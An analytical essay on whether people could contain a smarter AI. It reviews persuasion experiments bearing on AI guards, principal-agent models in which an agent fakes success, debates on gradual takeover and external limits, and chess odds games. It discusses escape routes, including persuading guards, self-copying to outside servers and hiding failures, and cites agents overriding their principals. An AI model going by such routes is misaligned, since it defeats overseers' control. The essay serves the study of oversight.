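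AI moved people's scores more than humans did, and it also moved more people from opposition to support. Of those who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans.

The AI normally answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

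This supports the skeptics in theory. Sentence for sentence, AI was no more persuasive than the best-prepared humans, so its advantage apparently came from saying more rather than from finding arguments that no person could think of. Overseers who let a system write as much as it likes would still face that advantage. Limiting how much the system can say, and how quickly, might reduce it without relying on the overseers' ability to resist persuasion.

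The fourth experiment measured behavior. The researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some talked to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and some had an unrelated chat. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type, which may have made them less persuasive than usual.

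This result counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the donors gave up money and the AI did far better than trained people. But a pound that someone has just received is easy to give up, and many people give to charity without any persuasion. The prediction therefore looks doubtful when the stakes are low. Nobody has yet shown that AI is better than skilled humans at getting people to make a large sacrifice, so for now the prediction stands when the stakes are high.

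### From a survey to a guard

Unlike these volunteers, a guard knows that the other party is an AI, has instructions not to release it, and could be fired or prosecuted for letting it out. Most of the volunteers had no reason to resist. They were also answering questions on which reasonable people disagree, so changing their minds broke no rule.

Knowing more about an issue seems to help people resist AI persuasion, but only a little. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Warnings may not help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The share of false claims in a conversation also had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up.

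Averages also don't show how a change is distributed across people, which matters most to a security team. An average rise of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13, or that one person in five moved by 65 and the rest didn't move. The second case is much worse if any one of five guards can open the door alone.

Ordinary human criminals also talk employees into breaching security. In July 2020, a group led, according to prosecutors, by a 17-year-old in Florida telephoned Twitter employees, obtained login details, and took over accounts belonging to Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Elon Musk. The employees did not know they were letting anyone in. Yudkowsky's rules would not have counted this as a win, since the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, but a real AI could escape without anyone knowingly releasing it. People do sometimes catch these attempts, however. During one of the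 incidents of 2026, a software maintainer rejected an AI's malicious code.

How long persuasion lasts matters differently for escape and takeover. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had disappeared. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

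A system that needed lasting public support would have to keep renewing its influence, but an escaping system might need a guard's agreement for only a minute. It wouldn't matter if the guard later regretted agreeing, as Tuxedage's gatekeeper did.

The experiments may understate what a widely used system could do, because each conversation was between strangers and lasted a few minutes. An AI that worked with the same people for a year could learn which of them were lonely, in debt or angry with their employer, and they might come to trust it. Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make the effects last or grow. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so even a very small chance of success with each person adds up. Most of these people have no power to release an AI, but some run servers, approve payments or install software, and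 don't think of themselves as guards.

Overseers can make the outcome depend much less on any one person's judgment. The game gives one gatekeeper sole authority, but an organization can require two people to approve any change in a system's access, and it can keep the second from talking to the system at all. If each had a one-in-ten chance of giving in, and their weaknesses were unrelated, both would give in one time in a hundred. The real figure would probably be higher, because the same argument might work on both.

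A waiting period would help too. The effect of persuasion fades, and a day's delay gives a guard time to check the facts with a colleague or another AI. The volunteers in the experiments heard only one persuader and nobody arguing the other side.

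## Do laws, markets and rivals bind a smarter agent?

Companies have long required two signatures on large payments because people sometimes cheat. Hanson thinks the laws, contracts and competition that restrain clever people will restrain clever machines in much the same way. He argues from economics, starting with what happens when one party delegates work to another.

### Do cleverer agents cost more to control?

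Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. A builder, for example, is the agent of the homeowner who hires him. He knows more about the work than the homeowner, and may use cheap materials or charge for hours he didn't work. His agency rent is what he earns, beyond the cost of his work, because the homeowner can't see everything he knows and does. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse*, Hanson distinguishes agency rent from agency failure, in which the principal gets less than it wanted, whether or not the agent gains.

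Hanson wrote the post in 2019 to answer Christiano's scenario of a gradual loss of control. Christiano first distinguishes goals that people can measure from goals they can't. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade a voter named Bob to choose Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expects AI to make organizations much better at hitting measurable targets, so that companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints and make people feel safer without making them safer. In his scenario, some systems later come to seek influence for its own sake, because systems that do so tend to spread. An automated company might then run off with the money, or an automated police force might defend itself against being switched off.

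Hanson took this to mean that rents and failures would grow so fast with AI's abilities that delegating would leave people worse off. He finds it more plausible that they grow in proportion. If an agent produces twice as much value, its rent and the losses from imperfect oversight also double, but the principal still gains. In economic models of delegation, agents typically reason perfectly in every situation, which makes them as intelligent as possible, yet their rents still tend to be modest. Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich 12-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing people to run the kingdom. He suspects that the child would do better with cleverer ministers.

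Economists have found that agents are harder to control when, among other things, they can hide what they know and do, their results are noisy, they have no close substitute, or they can easily coordinate with each other. Hanson's list of these conditions doesn't include intelligence. But his claim is about intelligence with everything else held equal, and a much more capable AI would probably change some of these conditions too. Its overseers might be unable to follow its work, and copies of a single model might coordinate more easily than human employees do.

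### How much is hiding worth?

An example with invented numbers separates the effect of intelligence from the effect of hiding. An owner gives an AI agent a job. Careful work costs the agent 10, in units of whatever it values, and succeeds 80% of the time. If the agent idles, the job succeeds 40% of the time anyway. The owner sees only whether the job succeeded, pays a bonus b if it did, and can't fine the agent if it didn't. The agent will work only if working pays at least as well as idling:

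0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b

The smallest bonus that satisfies this is 25. The agent then expects to receive 0.8 × 25 = 20 and spends 10 on the work, which leaves a rent of 10. This agent already reasons perfectly, so more intelligence would not raise the rent.

Now suppose the agent learns to make a failed job look like a success, so that an idle agent gets the bonus 70% of the time. The smallest bonus rises to 100. The agent expects to receive 80, spends 10, and keeps a rent of 70. If work costs c, and the agent gets the bonus with probability p when it works and q when it idles, then

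rent = qc / (p − q)

As q approaches p, the owner loses the ability to tell real work from imitation, and the rent needed to keep the agent working grows without limit.

| What the owner can check | Chance that an idle agent gets the bonus | Smallest bonus | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent worked | 0% | 12.5 | 0 |
| Whether the job really succeeded | 40% | 25 | 10 |
| Whether it seemed to succeed, with audits that expose two-thirds of the fakes | 50% | 33 | 17 |
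| Only whether it seemed to succeed | 70% | 100 | 70 |

Audits that miss a third of the fakes still cut the rent by about three-quarters. So Hanson is right that rationality alone doesn't raise the rent. The example also suggests that a more intelligent agent will cost its owner more if its skill at faking grows faster than the owner's skill at checking.

Even then, the owner is in no danger of an apocalypse, because the option of refusing to pay limits the loss. Suppose a real success is worth 100 to the owner. Without faking, the owner gets 80 on average, pays the agent 20 and keeps 60. With faking, the bonus needed to make the agent work would use up the whole 80, so the owner does better to pay nothing and accept the 40 that an idle agent produces. Faking therefore leaves the owner 20 worse off, and the agent earns nothing.

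But this agent can only work, idle or fake. Suppose it has another option the owner hasn't thought of, such as copying itself to servers elsewhere, which is worth 200 to the agent and costs the owner 1,000. A bonus of 25 or even 100 won't stop it, and the owner would have been far better off never using the agent. The calculation can't show whether a real system would have such an option, because we assumed it.

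### Who enforces the contract?

The researchers Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson made a similar objection in 2020. Most economic models of delegation assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, but many people who fear AI accidents expect that the principal won't. In an example Carlier and Davidson cite from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It invents a catalyst that works very quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone suffocates. A model in which the principal knew about the catalyst from the start would leave out the cause of the disaster.

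Carlier and Davidson also asked how often economists had studied principals who reason less well than their agents. After a long search and conversations with several specialists, they found two papers. Economists have more often studied the opposite case, such as firms that profit from their customers' mistakes. Hanson is right that the literature hasn't found smarter agents to be more troublesome, but economists have hardly studied the question. A small change in the models' assumptions can also produce a very different result, as the jump in rent from 10 to 70 shows.

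One branch of this research studies a problem similar to AI containment. It asks how a principal should limit what an agent may do when no payment is involved. But economists in this branch assume the agent can't break the limits, so we can't use their results to judge whether containment would hold.

Hanson replied that critics can attack any theory by pointing to its assumptions. Real employers are also unaware of much that their employees could do, he said, and economists would have had good reason to build better models if the ones that ignore this had failed to explain many real problems. He added that he had said people who think AI is radically different from every other agent should have to argue for it, and that he had never called the literature strong evidence against Christiano.

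That seems a fair demand for AI systems that do ordinary jobs under ordinary supervision. It is less persuasive for a system far more capable than its overseers, because the literature has few comparable cases. Carlier and Davidson concede that an AI catastrophe would involve unawareness on a much larger scale than employers normally face, and that this counts somewhat against the scenario. But they think such unawareness would follow fairly naturally from a sudden, massive gap in intelligence.

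Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that economists usually study agents whom a legal system can punish, which he thinks is why the agents' rents stay modest. In reply to Hanson's example of a child monarch, he cited real ones. Edward V of England was 12 when he became king in 1483. His uncle, who was supposed to protect him, took the throne within three months as Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief minister deposed him. Builders and fund managers rarely go that far because courts and police are stronger than they are, whereas a royal protector may command the only force that could stop him.

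These cases show what can happen without an enforcer, but they provide little evidence about the effect of intelligence. Ministers and generals have overthrown many adult rulers too. To learn whether a gap in understanding makes betrayal more likely, we would have to compare how often child and adult rulers lose their thrones, and these cases include only children who lost theirs.

Carlier and Davidson think people could enforce contracts on AIs about as capable as themselves, or on stronger ones with help from other AIs. They also argue that people would promptly stop using AIs whose contracts they couldn't enforce. Abandoning an AI works for failures that people notice and can undo, but it doesn't protect against an AI that cheats undetected or a copy that has already escaped.

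Some readers of this exchange suggested that an AI's contract is its training. An employer has to pay an employee who would rather be elsewhere, while a developer can try to create an agent that wants to do the job. If the developer succeeds, the owner may pay little rent. But this is control through the system's goals, so its success wouldn't show that outside restraints work.

A reader of *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse* pointed to a July 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes overrode their principal's wishes in a simple online shopping task. GPT-4, the more capable model, stuck more rigidly to its earlier training, while GPT-3.5 responded more to changes in who knew what. Both models are now old, and two models are too few to show whether such conflicts increase with intelligence.

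### Modest rents and a growing share

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. AI systems could save ordinary rents and eventually have more influence than people do. The economists' measure of rents would not include what the systems did with that influence. For example, if a bodyguard saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer, her rent still includes only the money.

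People could grow richer while losing control. Suppose AI systems hold 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while human wealth grows by 3%. After about 70 years, the AI systems would own half of all wealth, although people would be nearly eight times as rich as before. Christiano would count this as a serious loss, because he thinks people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their standard of living.

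Hanson accepts that something like this could happen. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he writes that AIs' wealth might outgrow humans' wealth if AIs are more patient, more productive or better protected from theft. He also expects AIs that make important decisions to collect agency rents, as human managers do. People might live comfortably but no longer run civilization. He notes that many critics would find this unacceptable even if the AIs had earned their position under the rules we now apply to each other. He and Christiano disagree more about how bad this outcome would be than about what might happen.

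Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, doubted Christiano's scenario because life has kept getting better since the industrial revolution, even as people have relied on more and more measurable targets and pursued them harder. This is good evidence against the idea that chasing such targets soon makes everyone poorer. It is weaker evidence about who ends up with influence, because the profits and promotions of the past two centuries all went to people.

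AI systems could gain this kind of influence without breaking any rule, so monitoring them for violations wouldn't prevent it. The rules would also have to limit what AI systems may own and which decisions people may hand to them. Current law helps because an AI system can't hold property in its own name. Its owners can keep what it earns, as long as they know about it.

### Rivals, revolts and owners who check

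Hanson doubts a sudden takeover mainly because innovations spread. He says early humans displaced related species because those species couldn't share innovations well. Since then, people have traded and copied ideas, and most of the world has gained from even the largest breakthroughs. In Quillette, he writes that he expects many organizations to supply many AIs, and the best system in each field to have several rivals of similar ability. No laboratory would then stay far enough ahead for its AI to overpower the rest.

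Hanson put the chance of a takeover by a self-improving AI at much less than 1%. It would require an advance that was unusually large, improved a wide range of abilities, and stayed secret within one project for a long time. Each of these is rare, so he thinks the combination is far rarer. One reader objected that the first two probably go together, because an AI that found a way to improve itself might make large gains in many fields at once. Suppose each of the three had a 10% chance. All three would happen one time in 1,000 if they were independent, but one time in 100 if a large advance always brought broad abilities with it. Hanson's scenario has further conditions, including owners who fail to notice that their system's goals have changed, so his estimate could be right even if the objection is correct.

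Competition protects better against a takeover than against an escape. Several companies with equally good systems could help one another find and resist a rogue AI, and none of their AIs would face a defenseless world. But each company would also have its own system to contain. If ten companies each had an independent 5% chance of an escape in a given year, at least one escape would occur in about 40% of years.

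The rivals' AIs could also join forces with the rogue. Hanson replies that working adults could likewise band together to seize the savings of the retired, but people usually don't do such things. He thinks kindness deters them less than fear of punishment and disapproval, and the worry that once such seizures became acceptable, they might be the next targets. AIs that expected to keep trading with people and with each other would have similar reasons to respect property.

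This reasoning applies best to AIs that differ from one another and have something to lose. Copies of one model might trust each other more than human conspirators do. Punishment deters an AI only if someone can identify it as the culprit and impose a penalty it wants to avoid, which would be hard with an escaped copy on a rented server.

Hanson also thinks confinement could cause a revolt, because AIs might rebel simply to own themselves. He expects they would gain little by it, since AIs are cheap to copy and competition would push their pay down to roughly the cost of their hardware and electricity. For the same reason, he says, people would lose little by freeing AIs, and he advises against enslaving any that might resent it. If he is right, very strict containment could be dangerous, but freeing a system is safe only if laws and rivals can restrain it afterward. The rest of his argument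 has to show that they can.

Until then, Hanson relies on owners to keep their AIs under control. He says owners test and monitor their AIs in detail because doing so is cheap and because failures could embarrass them and make them liable for damage. They can also test for deception and put a system in unusual situations, as employers do with people. He compares the worst failures to military coups and to managers who steal from the firm, which harm the organization but usually don't threaten the rest of the world.

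Owners can fail to see what an agent is doing even when they have strong reasons to watch it. In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson bankrupted the British bank Barings after hiding losses that reached £827 million. Leeson ran both the trading and the office that recorded the trades in Singapore, so his superiors in London depended on records that he controlled. Like the agent in our example, he could make failure look like success. A bank can prevent this by having somebody else keep the records, and an AI developer can similarly store a system's logs where the system can't alter them.

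Owners have less incentive to be careful when outsiders would bear most of the harm. Hanson suggests extending liability law to such cases and perhaps requiring insurance. But a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, while the firm's own expected loss is at most $100 million, a thousandth as much. Insurance would narrow this gap only as far as insurers could pay.

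### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor focus less on whether a powerful AI would obey the law than on keeping AI from becoming powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Barak and Edelman, they attribute the power of modern people to knowledge and tools, not biology. They accept that AI capabilities may increase indefinitely but deny that power has to increase with them. They say people worried about superintelligence doubt that capable systems can be kept from gaining power, and so concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals.

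*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, supports this distinction with examples from politics. Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because they reward strategic reasoning. In his view, Donald Trump doesn't owe his power to being the best planner on Earth. Patel allows that an AI could have a politician's skills and ambitions, but he doesn't think training AIs for work such as coding does much to produce them.

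oliviahelens replies that intelligence is necessary for power even if it isn't sufficient. Powerful people can't make themselves much smarter, so they hire physicists, and an AI could hire both people and other AIs. This is true, but hiring takes money or authority, and a president who hires physicists already has both. A system that starts with neither has to earn them, steal them or receive them from someone.

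People are already handing authority to AI. oliviahelens points out that many people let AI answer their email without checking its replies, and that the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's most advanced model for "all lawful purposes", which could include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, so their case for optimism doesn't cover some of the systems that may be given the most power.

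Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, examined in earlier sections, follow from this view. oliviahelens objects that the view is true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. After Garry Kasparov lost at chess to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he argued for years that teams of one human and one computer beat computers playing alone. By about 2013, the human no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Speed may matter in a contest over a computer network, where the overseers may have to let their own AI tools act without them.

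Narayanan and Kapoor share Kelly's doubt that anyone can rank minds on one scale of intelligence. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from AI Futures Project that Scott Alexander helped write, cites a half-serious paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on what we measure, but a jumbo jet is larger by any sensible standard. Like Felten's baseball example, this is a good answer to the doubt about ranking, but it doesn't affect the distinction between capability and power, because an agent can be more intelligent than humans and still lack the resources it needs to act.

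### Limits outside the machine

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on an AI's power are, and should be, external to the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, getting better at mathematics doesn't give an AI a bank account or a seat on a company's board. They add that controlling AI without relying on its goals being good "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs.

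They would use several kinds of restraint together, many of which engineers already apply to ordinary software:

- Least privilege gives a program only the access its task requires. An AI that books flights might get a payment card with a $2,000 limit and no access to the company's accounts.
- Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Regulators added them to stock markets after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.
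- Reversible actions let people undo a mistake after they discover it.
- Simpler, more reliable AI systems can watch more capable ones that people trust less.

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to audit AI systems periodically and step in when monitoring shows something unusual, instead of approving every action. If every action needed approval, they expect that reviewers would start approving without checking, or that careful companies would lose business to faster and less safe ones.

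Several of these limits don't depend on how intelligent the AI is. The bank will decline a $3,000 charge on the travel agent's card whether the AI is stupid or brilliant, unless it can break the bank's software or persuade someone to raise the limit. Greater intelligence helps with both, so external limits work best when the AI can't influence the people who enforce them or attack the software they rely on.

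Companies must also choose to use these protections. Narayanan and Kapoor think they usually will, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. In self-driving cars, they note, Waymo was cautious and now leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and later shut down, and Uber had to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a few companies in an industry where failures are easy to see. An AI that quietly exceeds its permissions may harm nobody for months, and others may find out before its owner does.

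They acknowledge that companies have often competed by cutting corners on safety, as American mines, meatpackers and steamboat operators did in the 19th century. Workers and customers couldn't easily judge the danger and bore much of the cost. Regulation helped by making the companies pay. oliviahelens thinks the race to build advanced AI makes the market less able to discipline even developers who care about safety. Many of them believe that a well-behaved system must be built first to prevent a catastrophe, so they have a reason to hurry.

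Narayanan and Kapoor stress how slowly hospitals and courts adopt new AI. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Alexander and his coauthors reply that the most aggressive users matter more than the most careful. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys asked about different uses, so both could be accurate. Slow average adoption would limit AI's effect on the economy, but it would do less to prevent an escape, because a single careless operator can cause one.

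The AI Futures Project expects AI laboratories, governments and armed forces to matter most. Laboratories get the newest systems first, know how to use them, and face little regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor say risks come from deploying AI rather than developing it, which gives society time to prepare. But a laboratory that lets an unreleased model write code on its own network has already deployed it as far as containment is concerned. Regulators and customers outside the laboratory can do little about a system they don't know exists.

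Alexander and his coauthors agree that control is an important part of safety while AI is close to the human level, and that it could give us time to find something better. They doubt it would work against a far more capable system. They quote a joke by computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will protect you from everyone except the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and nothing will protect you from the Mossad. Ordinary computer security relies on knowing who your friends are, and on attackers who won't spend a fortune on you and can't escape the law forever. Spy agencies can't count on any of this, so they also worry about whether their own people are loyal. Alexander and his coauthors conclude that the equivalent for AI is making sure the system doesn't want to harm us.

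The comparison somewhat understates what outside limits can do. The Mossad is dangerous because it has thousands of employees, a government's money and legal protection at home, while a newly trained AI has only what its owners give it. The AI would resemble the Mossad only after gaining a lot of power, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent. Spy agencies also don't rely on loyalty alone. They tell even trusted officers only what they need to know, so that one traitor can't betray everything.

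Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander mostly doesn't address their argument. His case depends on AI systems improving themselves until they far exceed human ability, but Narayanan and Kapoor think better technical design can't overcome the obstacles outside the system. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves such self-improvement.

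Some of those obstacles are firmer than others. The speed of light is fixed, but people can repeal a regulation or raise a spending limit. The AI Futures Project suggests that laboratories could use superintelligent systems to influence officials and cut red tape. The systems' owners would then be loosening the restraints on them, perhaps because the systems had served them well. Other people may remove the limits out of curiosity or malice. oliviahelens recalls ChaosGPT, an AI agent that an anonymous developer told to destroy humanity in 2023. It did little beyond posting threats on Twitter, because the model behind it wasn't capable of much more.

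## How large a disadvantage can a smarter player overcome?

A spending limit or a closed network connection handicaps an AI without making it less intelligent. Nobody knows how to measure how much intelligence would make up for such a handicap, but chess players can measure how much skill makes up for missing pieces. A strong player facing a weak one may give "odds", which means starting without a knight, a rook or even the queen.

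Chess also has a precise scale of skill, the Elo rating, which rises and falls with a player's results. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts a beginner at about 1000 and a strong club player at 1800. Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2882, and the best programs are above 3600. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

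E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one-half and a loss as 0.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the program Stockfish 800 rating points above Carlsen at his best, which amounts to odds of about 100 to 1 in its favor. The formula that converts rating gaps into odds is only a rough guide for much larger gaps, because players so far apart seldom meet.

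### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, whose rating is about 1100, had a chance of roughly one in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish 14 on equal terms, according to the formula. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, reports what happened after taking some of Stockfish's pieces away.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Won 9 games of 10 |
| Two bishops | Won 2 of 4 |
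| Rook | First win after about 50 games |
| Knight | Lost every game |

titotal won by avoiding bad blunders and trading pieces whenever possible. By the usual count (9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. After both sides trade off all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

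Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity facing a superintelligent AI to an amateur facing a chess grandmaster. He thought the details of the fight hardly mattered, because the amateur should expect to lose. titotal answers that an amateur with an extra queen should expect to win. If people caught a rogue AI early, they would have the world's armies on their side, and the AI would still need their electricity. titotal admits that we can't learn from the experiment how big an advantage over an AI would be equivalent to a queen.

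The skeptical paper *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that losing its queen would lower the rating of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, from about 3500 to about 1500, so a grandmaster should beat it easily.

Many readers of *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the LessWrong version of titotal's essay, objected that Stockfish was the wrong program to test. Stockfish picks the move that works best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, and it has no way of choosing the one most likely to confuse a human. One reader compared it to a rogue AI that never sends its designs to a laboratory because it assumes the staff are as clever as it is and will see what the designs are for. Readers suggested that a program built to exploit human mistakes would do much better.

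### Leela without its queen

They were right. Volunteers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, to play without particular pieces, and anyone can challenge these versions on the chess site Lichess.

| Missing from Leela's side | Opponent | Starting time per player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes | No losses in about 180 games, about 15% drawn |
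| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen (the opponent gives up a knight) | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes | Lost 14–20 |

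Three Leela Chess Zero sources cover the Lenderman match (*Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games*, 2024), the rook results (*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025) and Xiong's score (*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, gave the other two results in a forum reply to M ANSARI (*I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*). The Benjamin match took place before a major upgrade in February 2025.

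*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes three matches between the chess engine Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players. Leela won 14–2 starting without a knight and 9.5–4.5 starting without a rook. Starting without its queen, it drew a match played at an even faster speed.

The skeptics' estimate of 1500 was too low by hundreds of points. By December 2025, a human needed to be nearly an International Master, a title for players rated around 2400, to break even with the queenless bot in fast games. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* describes the statistics from online play as biased in Leela's favor, but the organizers in Jerusalem paid prizes for wins and draws, so the players there had good reason to try.

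The skeptics can point out that Leela does worse when its human opponents get more time. Without a rook, it performed like a player rated 2909 in three-minute games but only 2321 in 90-minute games, although it moved quickly in both. By the Elo formula, a gain of nearly 600 points would raise a human's expected score from 50% to 97%. The comparison is imperfect because the Jerusalem players were mostly young and probably stronger than their ratings. But Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) found a similar spread for the queenless bot, which performed at 2000 to 2700 depending on the time allowed.

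Time to think may therefore help overseers as much as any other advantage, provided they can make the AI wait. Chess players have to take turns, but as one LessWrong reader pointed out, a fast AI in the real world could make a thousand moves for each of ours.

Overseers also have an easier task than a chess player who wants to win, because a draw is good enough for them. The humans in Jerusalem won only 5 of their 31 games against the rookless bot, but they drew another 8. A forum member with a Lichess rating of about 2080 played the bot in 14 three-minute games and drew five, several of them by locking the pawns together and shuffling his king back and forth. Sealing off an AI's computer is similar, because it only has to keep the AI from getting through. But he lost the other nine games, and the bot's settings make it accept draws fairly readily.

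### Thinking harder about the wrong opponent

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) shows how much depends on understanding the opponent. A chess program explores possible continuations before it moves. In a standard search, the longer the program runs, the better the replies it predicts from its opponent. Joshi's method stops improving these predicted replies after looking at a position a set number of times, but keeps improving the program's own moves. Joshi tested both methods against the same opponent, with the program playing without a queen each time.

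| Positions examined per move | Wins with standard search | Wins when the program expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Extra computation eventually made the program worse when it used the standard method, but made it much better when it modeled its opponent more realistically. So skeptics are right that raw problem-solving ability may not overcome a large handicap. But titotal's experiment measured the limits of a program that had no knowledge of human weaknesses, and a language model learns a great deal about them from its training data.

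The weaker player needs some skill to use an advantage. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon give a piece away by mistake. Similarly, the value of an off switch depends heavily on whether overseers notice trouble in time.

### Ceilings

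In some contests, extra skill stops helping at a fairly low level. Anyone who learns to play tic-tac-toe perfectly can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Chess probably has such a ceiling too, since most experts think perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. But a ceiling protects the weaker player only if that player can reach it, and no human plays chess perfectly, so it doesn't help a grandmaster facing Stockfish.

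Defenders can use encryption to limit what a smarter opponent can do. A 2,048-bit RSA key, a common way of protecting data, depends on a number of about 617 digits that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds one of the primes can work out the private key, but no amount of intelligence can make it feasible to find one by brute force. There are about 10^305 primes of the right size. If every atom in the observable universe had tested a trillion trillion of them per second since the Big Bang, they would have covered less than one part in 10^180.

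The ceiling applies only to brute force, however, and an AI that wants to read a message might think of other methods. Mathematicians already have ways of factoring numbers that are vastly faster than brute force. These are still too slow for a key this long, but nobody has proved that a fast enough one doesn't exist. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor such a key quickly. An intruder could also avoid factoring altogether by copying the key from its owner's computer.

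Kelly suspects that intelligence has a ceiling and that we may be close to it. He argues that reason must be finite and asks what evidence we have that "the limit is not us". The neuroscientist Erik Hoel expanded on Kelly's argument about tradeoffs, pointing to savants who are brilliant at one thing and struggle with others.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to both. Among most people, mental abilities tend to rise together, which we wouldn't expect if each came at the expense of the others. Many of the known limits on the brain are biological. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, thinking uses a lot of energy, and neurons much smaller than ours would fire at random too often. A data center has none of these problems. The essay also accepts that an AI's intelligence can't be infinite, but says a dangerous AI only has to get past "human-level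 defenses".

That last point seems to me the right test of Kelly's suggestion, because it would hold even if the ceiling were low. By the Elo formula, an advantage of just 100 points gives an expected score of 64%. And even if the best human minds were at the maximum, a tired network administrator of average ability wouldn't be. Chess gives a little direct evidence about the ceiling, since programs are now rated more than 700 points above the best human who ever played. There may be less room above us in other skills, such as long-range forecasting, where chaos might limit accuracy.

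### Knowing who will win

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, use chess to argue that we can often predict who will win without predicting how. Someone playing Stockfish can be almost certain of losing but can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish. They conclude that the fact that nobody can describe exactly how a superintelligent AI would beat us is no reason to think it wouldn't.

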